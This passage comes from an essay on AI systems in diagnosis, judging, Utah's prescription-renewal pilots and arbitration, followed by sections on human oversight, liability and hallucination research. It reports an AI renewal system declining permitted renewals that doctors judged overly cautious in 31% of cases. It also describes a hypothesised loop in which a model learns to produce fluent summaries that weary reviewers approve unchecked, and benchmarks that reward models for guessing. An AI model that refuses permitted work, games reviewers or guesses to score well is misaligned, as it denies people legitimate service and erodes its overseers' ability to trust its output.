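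### Models against physicians

The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), tested GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Markers scored the final diagnosis and the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possibility and the next steps. Doctors with their usual reference sources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored barely higher. The model alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored about 90%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points because there were so few cases.

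Goh and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a trial of 92 doctors on decisions made after diagnosis, such as whether to start a risky treatment. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as doctors who used it, and those doctors scored higher than doctors who did not. *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, first released by Peter Brodeur and colleagues in 2024 and later extended, went beyond prepared cases to real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors and o1, another OpenAI model, diagnosed the patients from the same written records at three points in the visit: arrival, the first examination by a doctor, and admission. Other doctors, who did not know which diagnoses came from the model, rated the model's higher at all three points. The gap was widest on arrival, when the records contained the least information.

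In all these trials, someone else had already gathered the facts. The person who writes up a case chooses which symptoms to mention, whereas a real patient may talk about her knee for ten minutes before she mentions chest pain. Two studies from technology companies tried to include this fact-gathering. In Google's *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), actors played patients in 159 scenarios and described their symptoms by text chat, either to the company's AMIE system or to one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. In Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system had to ask for each fact and order each test in 304 difficult published cases. It reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of them, compared with 20% for a group of 21 doctors.

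Both set-ups put the doctors at a disadvantage. Most doctors do not normally examine patients by typing, and Microsoft barred the doctors in its study from looking anything up or asking a colleague. Its cases were also medical puzzles, so the study provides little evidence about recognising a patient who has nothing seriously wrong.

It is harder to get facts from ordinary people than from trained actors. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), gave 1,298 British adults a written medical scenario and asked them to work out what was wrong. Models given the full scenario named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who described the scenario to the same models in their own words did so less than 34.5% of the time, partly because they left out details that mattered. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask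 better questions. But a score on written cases cannot replace a test with the people who will use the system.

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as GPT-4 often did on clinical questions in research DeVita cites. It may then fail when a patient differs in a detail the reasoning got wrong, and a test that scores only the answer would not reveal the problem.

### Models against judges

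Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a later biopsy. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether an appeal was decided correctly, so a comparison between an AI system and judges depends heavily on what the researchers count as an error.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case file had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

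This experiment measured what influenced the decisions and had no set of correct answers to check them against. Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), came closer to counting errors. It used a newer model, GPT-5, to repeat an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law governs a claim when an accident involves people from different states. Some participants had to apply a rule, which selects the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, which selects the state with the closest connection to the case. A decision counted as an error if it departed from the law the experimenters considered applicable. The judges were right only about half the time, while GPT-5 made no errors under either the rule or the standard.

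If the law had one right answer here, the judges did badly. People plan their lives and buy insurance on the assumption that courts will apply the law as written. Deciding by sympathy is also unfair to litigants who are equally deserving but less likeable. But when half of a group of federal judges disagree with the answer key, the key should be rechecked, especially when the legal standard lets judges weigh one connection against another.

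University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner, gives the usual names for the two styles. A formalist judge follows the rules strictly, while a realist is also influenced by fairness and sympathy. Which is better depends partly on how good the rules are. Suppose the warehouse worker misses the deadline for an appeal because she was in hospital. A formalist will accept her late appeal if the rules allow one for a good reason, but will reject it if whoever wrote the rules forgot about people in hospital. A realist might still accept it. Legislators may also have written some strict rules expecting judges to soften them.

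Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the first experiment, concludes that AI should support human judges rather than reproduce everything they do. That is reasonable, given that the model applied the law rigidly in that test. The second experiment is stronger evidence for using the model, but only on technical questions where the parties mainly need the law applied correctly.

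### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic decide whether to renew patients' prescriptions, under an agreement that suspends some of the state's usual rules. Patients pick one of about 190 drugs, answer questions about their health and pay $4. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewing what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections are excluded, and that the system should refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

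Doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they are sent to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 after they are sent, and then the system works alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second stage, in which the company checks a 10% sample. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal.

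Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The doctors thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew on clinical grounds. Too much caution is safer than too little, but each unnecessary referral takes up time that the system was meant to save doctors.

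Doctronic's own doctors supplied these figures, and the 97% comes from a generous rule. When two doctors disagree about a renewal, the system gets credit if either of them would have allowed it. Nonalgorithmic reports that in later data, covering January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the system on each. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. The company reports no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review its figures.

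One of Doctronic's founders told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company said that the system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article in favour of the pilot, gives the same figure for treatment but adds that the top diagnosis matched in only 81%. These figures cannot show that the AI is safer than doctors, because a measure of agreement counts against the system each time it avoids a mistake the doctors made.

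The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, gives a more useful comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. By that measure, the AI is about as good as another doctor. But doctors who see the same short questionnaire may agree and still be wrong about the patient.

The main medical objection to the pilot is that the system may lack information needed to judge a renewal. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board that a renewal may depend on recent symptoms, laboratory results, side effects and whether the patient has been taking the drug properly. Some of the drugs on the list need regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system could access those tests, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the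 system does not see."

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require that the system have access to patients' existing records, and weighs the benefits against the information that clinicians across the country routinely have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison for this position. If a busy doctor usually renews thyroid tablets without looking at the last blood test, the system is no worse for doing the same. That might still be a poor standard for software, since linking the software to the records could be easier than giving every doctor more time.

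The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state refused, saying that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every decision (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). That addressed the immediate worry about safety, but not the later stages, when the doctors step back.

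The benefits are also unproven. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines, and blamed about 30% of the problem on difficulty getting a prescription. If even a small part of that were true, faster renewals could outweigh a fair number of mistakes. But after about three months, the state wrote on its page about the pilot that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience and round-the-clock service in several languages.

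Utah has since approved similar schemes that close some of the gaps. August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs. Its agreement includes better links to health records and an outside evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says August AI will check each request against a national prescription database.

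Another company, Nolla Health, goes further and lets its AI write first prescriptions, but only for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and after that at least 10% of prescriptions monthly. The likely side effects are redness and peeling, so even a careless prescription should do limited harm.

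### An arbitrator that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute hearings, has been more cautious. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence and lets the parties correct the summary before it drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

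Limiting the service to written disputes removes much of the fact-gathering problem, because a human arbitrator would also decide from the documents alone. Showing the parties the summary first gives them a chance to catch a hallucinated invoice or a missing argument, since they know their case far better than a reviewer new to it. This check does not catch errors in the reasoning that follows, so the quality of the award still depends on how closely the arbitrator reads the draft.

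This case is also easier to defend than most because the parties consent to it. Two building firms with lawyers can decide whether the lower cost is worth the risk of a bad decision, a choice the warehouse worker doesn't have.

### Rare and severe errors

Any comparison between a system and people has to include how much harm their mistakes do, because a system can make fewer mistakes and still do more harm. Suppose doctors would make 300 mistakes in 10,000 prescription renewals and a system would make 100. If the doctors' mistakes cause a few days of mild side effects, but ten of the system's put patients in hospital, patients would be better off with the doctors.

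Averages can hide such errors even from a careful tester. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes software that looks for plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose a blood cancer. These may make up as little as 1% of the cells in a sample, so a program that missed every one of them could still classify 99% of cells correctly. Even a program that finds most plasma cells may miss an unusual form that is most common in aggressive disease, when the patient most needs a correct result. Gitau recommends reporting results separately for each subtype. He also notes that experts disagree about borderline cells, so a program's score partly measures its agreement with whoever labelled them.

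Defenders of the system fairly reply that people also make rare and terrible mistakes. Restricting what the system may decide can also reduce the damage. Utah's ban on controlled drugs and Nolla's restriction to acne creams both limit how bad a mistake can be, and ordinary software can enforce such limits whatever the model produces. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law that would allow clinical AI to act without prior review only under a temporary, audited agreement like Doctronic's.

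Where the possible harm is serious, it takes many cases to show that errors are rare enough. If a reviewer finds no serious error in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A clean record over the first 250 renewals in a group of medicines is therefore compatible with a serious error rate as high as 1 in 83. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error. At the rate requests arrived in the pilot's first nine months, that would take nearly ten years, even if the system completed every request. The same arithmetic applies to doctors. Without a count of their serious errors on similar renewals, even a spotless record for the system would not show whether it or the doctors err less.

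## The case that organisations, not reviewers, must answer

On the third view, the organisation that runs a system should answer for the result, because it chooses the model and decides how many files a reviewer must get through in a day. It is also the only one that can run 30,000 test cases or count serious errors across its reviewers, which a doctor who checks renewals in Utah cannot do. If a reviewer with 96 seconds per file takes the blame for an invented lifting test, the organisation has little reason to give her more time.

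### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in automated systems can serve a purpose similar to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, though she had limited control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

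On an Airbus, the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer, which moves the aircraft's control surfaces. The computer normally overrides any command that would make the aircraft unable to fly. If it loses a reading it needs, it gives the pilots primary control and drops some of these protections. On Flight 447, this happened with two junior pilots in charge:

1. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, and an alarm told the pilots that the controls had changed mode.
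2. A second alarm warned that the aircraft was off its planned altitude. One pilot pulled back his stick to climb, and seconds later a synthetic voice announced "STALL", meaning that the wings were meeting the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but he kept raising it.
3. The other pilot tried to take over. The sticks gave neither man any sense of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. After 77 seconds they were still above 30,000 feet, high enough to recover.
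4. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, and it reached 41. The computer treated that figure as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot did the right thing and lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back.
5. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators named the crew's responses among the causes, along with their training and how the aircraft's systems gave them feedback. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when a handover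 goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

The pilots made a terrible mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. But she argues that years of automated flying had given the two junior pilots little practice at flying by hand, and that the aircraft then confused them in an emergency. The pilots therefore deserved some of the blame, but not all of it. A reviewer of disability claims is in some ways worse off than the pilots were, because no alarm sounds when a model invents a lifting test.

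Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame in lawsuits and newspapers fell on the manufacturer's software. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and it had already been traced, after months of inquiry, by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones when an accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking. The driver may also have been watching television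 on her phone.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is, but they do suggest that reviewers are at risk of it. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, a reviewer had access to the evidence in the file, and people can easily overlook that she had no time to read it.

### Policies that depend on the reviewer

Many governments have laws that rely on a human reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials remain free to overrule the software. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of these seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer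 must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

Green first finds that little evidence supports these policies. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. According to the research he reviews, officials with real discretion tend to overrule software in the wrong cases, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. He also points out that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

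His second finding is that the policies make flawed software easier to adopt and leave front-line staff to take the blame for it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers who rely on such a tool without checking its matches deserve criticism, but so does the chief who kept it in use.

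In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and a score that can do that raises all the doubts about accuracy that led the court to insist on discretion.

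Green would make an agency justify both the algorithm and the human oversight, in two stages, before using either. He doesn't want to remove the reviewers and let the software run alone.

1. The agency writes a report. It first rules out uses that violate basic rights, among which Green counts police facial recognition. It then assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm has earned trust in rigorous, open tests. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also provide evidence that they can, from experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job.
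2. The agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion, with few or no people involved. If the algorithm was untrustworthy, people alone would make the decisions that need a lot of discretion. In all other cases people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. On the warehouse worker's claim, software might put her records in date order. But it takes discretion to judge whether a woman who can lift 10 pounds once can hold down a job, so the agency would have to show that examiners decide such cases better with a model's draft.

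This is a demanding test, and the present system does not have to pass it. Staff may keep making mistakes for years while the agency runs experiments on a tool that makes fewer. Elected councils can also approve bad systems. Still, Green is asking for much of the evidence that supporters of automation need for their own case. His review mostly concerns software that produces a score, and he grants that better design might improve oversight somewhat. He also cites one exception to his pessimism: child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were found to have overridden many of an algorithm's errors.

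### Oversight that wears out the overseer

Reviewing a score is simpler than supervising an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a series of steps, such as opening files, sending messages and making payments. In a position paper of August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents damages a person's ability to supervise them.

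Part of the problem is that an agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. That is also much of Elish's explanation for Flight 447.

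Mitchell and colleagues fear that the damage could feed on itself:

1. A tired reviewer approves a confident, fluent summary without checking it.
2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of good work and trains the model on it.
3. The model produces more summaries that are easy to approve, and reviewers check even less.

They present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened in any particular product. But a developer could create it without bad intentions, just by measuring approval because it is easier to count than correctness.

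They assign part of the remedy to each of the two kinds of organisation. Developers should build software that makes people think at the right moments. It might prompt the examiner to record her own view of the claim before it displays the model's, or ask her "what evidence would change your mind?" It should also save her attention for steps that need judgement and leave the rest to automatic checks.

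Deployers should provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks, train them to spot errors and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also ensure that reviewers don't benefit from approving a result, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A disability office could plant known errors, such as a draft that cites a lifting test that never took place, to see whether reviewers notice. If one examiner misses the error, she may need a rest, but if most do, the office has probably set the caseload too high.

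Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff. A manager who disciplined examiners for every missed error would recreate the crumple zone. Some of the other measures are new proposals from Mitchell and colleagues, who call for research on how well such measures work.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must decide whether to let it act. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations are necessary, but say they can increase misplaced trust and will not help an exhausted employee. The third is that well-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody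 has demonstrated the advances this would take. That is sound about today's agents, but it gives no reason to keep a reviewer where tests show that she makes results worse.

### Whose agent is it?

Breaks, training and smaller caseloads cost money, and a company may not pay for them unless errors cost it more. In *AI and Liability*, an essay prompted by a German ruling against Google, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should impose that cost. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person or organisation. An employee who signs a contract for his company, for example, binds the company to it. Schneier and Sanders would likewise treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They think a company should be liable for a model's inaccurate summary if it would be liable for the same summary by a human writer.

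Schneier and Sanders' main reason is that a company able to blame faulty AI would have an incentive to replace its writers, lawyers and doctors with systems that are "not only cheaper, but also absolve employers whenever they make a mistake". Holding the company liable would remove that advantage. It might also make some AI doctors and lawyers too expensive to run, an outcome Schneier and Sanders say they accept.

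This need not prevent the use of a system that errs less than people do. If organisations had to pay the same amount for a human error as for a machine's, the more accurate option would also be cheaper to insure. But the incentive to choose it fails when victims don't sue. Suppose a private disability insurer saves $50 a claim by using a model that wrongly refuses two more people in every 100 than its staff did. Each one who sues costs the insurer $10,000. If they all sue, the extra errors cost an average of $200 per claim, and the insurer should keep its staff. If only one in ten does, they cost $20, and the insurer saves money by using the model. A public agency is under even less pressure, because taxpayers fund whatever it pays out.

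Desai (2026) would use agency law to identify the problems with AI agents but look to software engineering for solutions, instead of applying to software rules made for people. He thinks the way engineers already divide work between computers can control software more firmly than the law can control a human agent. In a benefits office, for instance, the computer that sends the letters could reject any draft that cites a page missing from the file. Such checks complement liability, which gives the organisation a reason to build what no reviewer could build herself.

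Legislators and courts have begun to move in this direction. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, describe a Stanford white paper's argument that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. It is less clear how deployers and developers should share liability. A US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Workday might then be liable along with the employers who used its software.

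### Decisions that nobody should automate

Some critics think that compensation and better supervision come too late, because the organisation should never have automated the decision. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes the underlying point that whether a system should have power over people is a question that comes before whether it uses that power fairly. It also argues that critics of automated decisions often call them illegitimate without saying carefully what legitimacy requires.

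Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object specifically to systems that use machine learning to predict an outcome for a person and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The bail program in the New York study is an example. They collected 47 possible cases from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and investigating child abuse. They found concrete or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology they offer 27 questions for challenging one.

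The first flaw they identify bears directly on the argument for bail algorithms. Kleinberg and others had compared some policy decisions to carrying an umbrella, which requires only a good forecast because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that few social decisions work like this. A high bail amount can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a court that only predicts who will fail to appear may never consider how to help people turn up.

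The warehouse worker's claim mostly falls outside their definition. An examiner has to establish what she can do now, and Wang and colleagues exclude programs that apply existing eligibility rules or imitate past human judgements, though they do not call these legitimate either. A language model comes within their target when an official asks it to forecast what someone will do. Even then it differs from the systems they studied, because developers did not train it specifically to predict that outcome. Their objections therefore carry over unevenly:

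| Objection | Their example | Does it apply to a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Higher bail can cause reoffending | Only if officials act on its forecasts |
| The system predicts a poor substitute for what matters | Healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs | In another form: training rewards answers that people like, which may be wrong |
| Training data do not match the cases in use | A bail tool used where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data | Yes |
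| Individual lives are hard to predict | COMPAS, with 137 inputs, did little better than a formula with two | Only to forecasts |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly rated some groups as high-risk more often | Yes, but the mathematical limit concerns risk scores |
| People cannot effectively contest the result | A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud | Yes |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed kidney score that would have rewarded earlier kidney failure | Yes, if claimants learn which phrases it favours |

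The mathematical limit on fairness applies when two groups have different rates of the predicted outcome. Suppose a risk score is equally well calibrated for both groups, so that 60% of the people it rates as high-risk miss court, as do 20% of those it rates as low-risk. It rates 50 of 100 defendants as high-risk in one group and 20 of 100 in the other. In the first group, 60 people would turn up, and the score wrongly rates 20 of them (33%) as high-risk. In the second, 72 would turn up, and it wrongly rates 8 of them (11%) as high-risk. A developer who evened out these error rates would lose the equal calibration. No such limit applies to invented lifting tests, though a model may still invent them more often for some claimants than for others.

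The objection about contesting results matters most for language models. The fraud system that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Wang and colleagues write that many accusations rested on incorrect data and that the parents had no means of redress. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. A proper way to contest decisions requires staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Hallucinations add to that work, because somebody has to search the file to establish that a test the model reported never took place.

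Supporters of automation point out that human judgement has several of the same flaws. Wang and colleagues agree, but note that an agency can also use a simple published formula, which often predicts about as well as machine learning and lets people see how it works. For a language model that reads files, their argument supports a ban less than a requirement that the organisation be able to afford a fresh human decision whenever someone objects.

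### Would anyone still be careful?

Making an organisation answer may leave nobody in it feeling responsible. The examiner might assume that the vendor tested the model, while the vendor assumes that the agency did and the manager assumes that the examiner reads every file. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Elish notes that Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example because so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to see which individuals were responsible.

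American aviation law takes the opposite approach and makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Elish thinks this is unfair now that pilots share control with software. She also acknowledges that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer, which happened while this rule was in force. The rule may have had little to do with the improvement, but this strict personal duty evidently did not prevent it.

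Supporters of organisational accountability can accept much of this, because an organisation can answer through named people. One official would answer for adopting the model and another for setting the caseload, each for a choice she controls. Green's written justification would record who made those choices and on what evidence. If no one were named, taxpayers would pay for a fine on the Social Security Administration, and it might not affect anyone who chose the model.

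Another objection comes from professional ethics. A doctor who signs a prescription assures the patient that she has judged it suitable. Hospital policy may let her rely on the model, but the patient did not agree to that policy. Nor can the policy substitute for her judgement, since a hospital could then remove the need for medical judgement just by issuing a policy.

This is a good reason to keep the professional's duty, but it does not excuse the hospital. Blaming the doctor does not require blaming the manager less. If she signs 300 prescriptions unread, she is at fault for signing them and he is at fault for demanding 300. She would have a duty to refuse, and the hospital would have a duty to let her refuse without losing her job. A junior claims reviewer has less power to refuse than a doctor backed by a licence and a professional body, which is a reason to expect less of the reviewer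 and more of the agency. But if the agency gives the reviewer an hour with the file and she still approves the invented lifting test without looking for it, she should answer for that herself.

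## How often models hallucinate and whether they can tell

Models differ widely in how often they hallucinate and how well they recognise when their answers are doubtful, and the same model can do well on one task and badly on another. Published figures are easy to misread because researchers use "hallucination rate" for several quantities.

### Facts with no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models guess. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, and the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for answering "I don't know".

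Spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times in training data, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another. Einstein's birthday is in so many documents that models seldom get it wrong, but a date that appeared in a single obituary is much harder to reproduce. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

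The paper's main proof connects writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

1. Collect statements of which half are true and half are plausible falsehoods, such as correct and incorrect birthdays.
2. Use the model to sort them. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, and as false otherwise.
3. Count how often this sorting is wrong.
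4. The error share in what the model writes is then at least about twice the error share in the sorting.

The exact result subtracts two corrections from that minimum. One is small when possible falsehoods far outnumber truths, as with birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. The other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, pushes it towards such a match. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the sorting is wrong about half the time, so a model that tries to state those birthdays will get nearly all of them wrong.

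The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for errors on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The estimate comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be new to her list. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the minimum for language models, which did not allow for models that can say "I don't know".

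This explains invented birthdays better than invented court cases. Published works usually appear in many documents, so a model should have had many chances to learn their titles, yet false references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, and suggest that a language model is a worse store of titles than a database.

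The proof also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless for reading medical records. If the warehouse worker's file contains no lifting test, the only good answer is that the file doesn't contain one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But developers choose between models and training methods partly by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and most benchmarks count only correct answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it says it doesn't know.

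OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini would rank higher on correct answers alone, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

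This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

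*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence should decline. It should answer at every lower threshold in the table.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
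|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT once had them, and some Indian entrance exams have used them too. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty and that the main benchmarks should apply it, since developers can ignore a separate test for hallucination. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does. They point out that an invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. But the harm depends on the user and the task, so they settle for an openly stated threshold, even an arbitrary one. A disability office could base its threshold on the harm, because it knows what would happen to the warehouse worker if she lost her income over an invented test.

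### Do models respond to the penalty?

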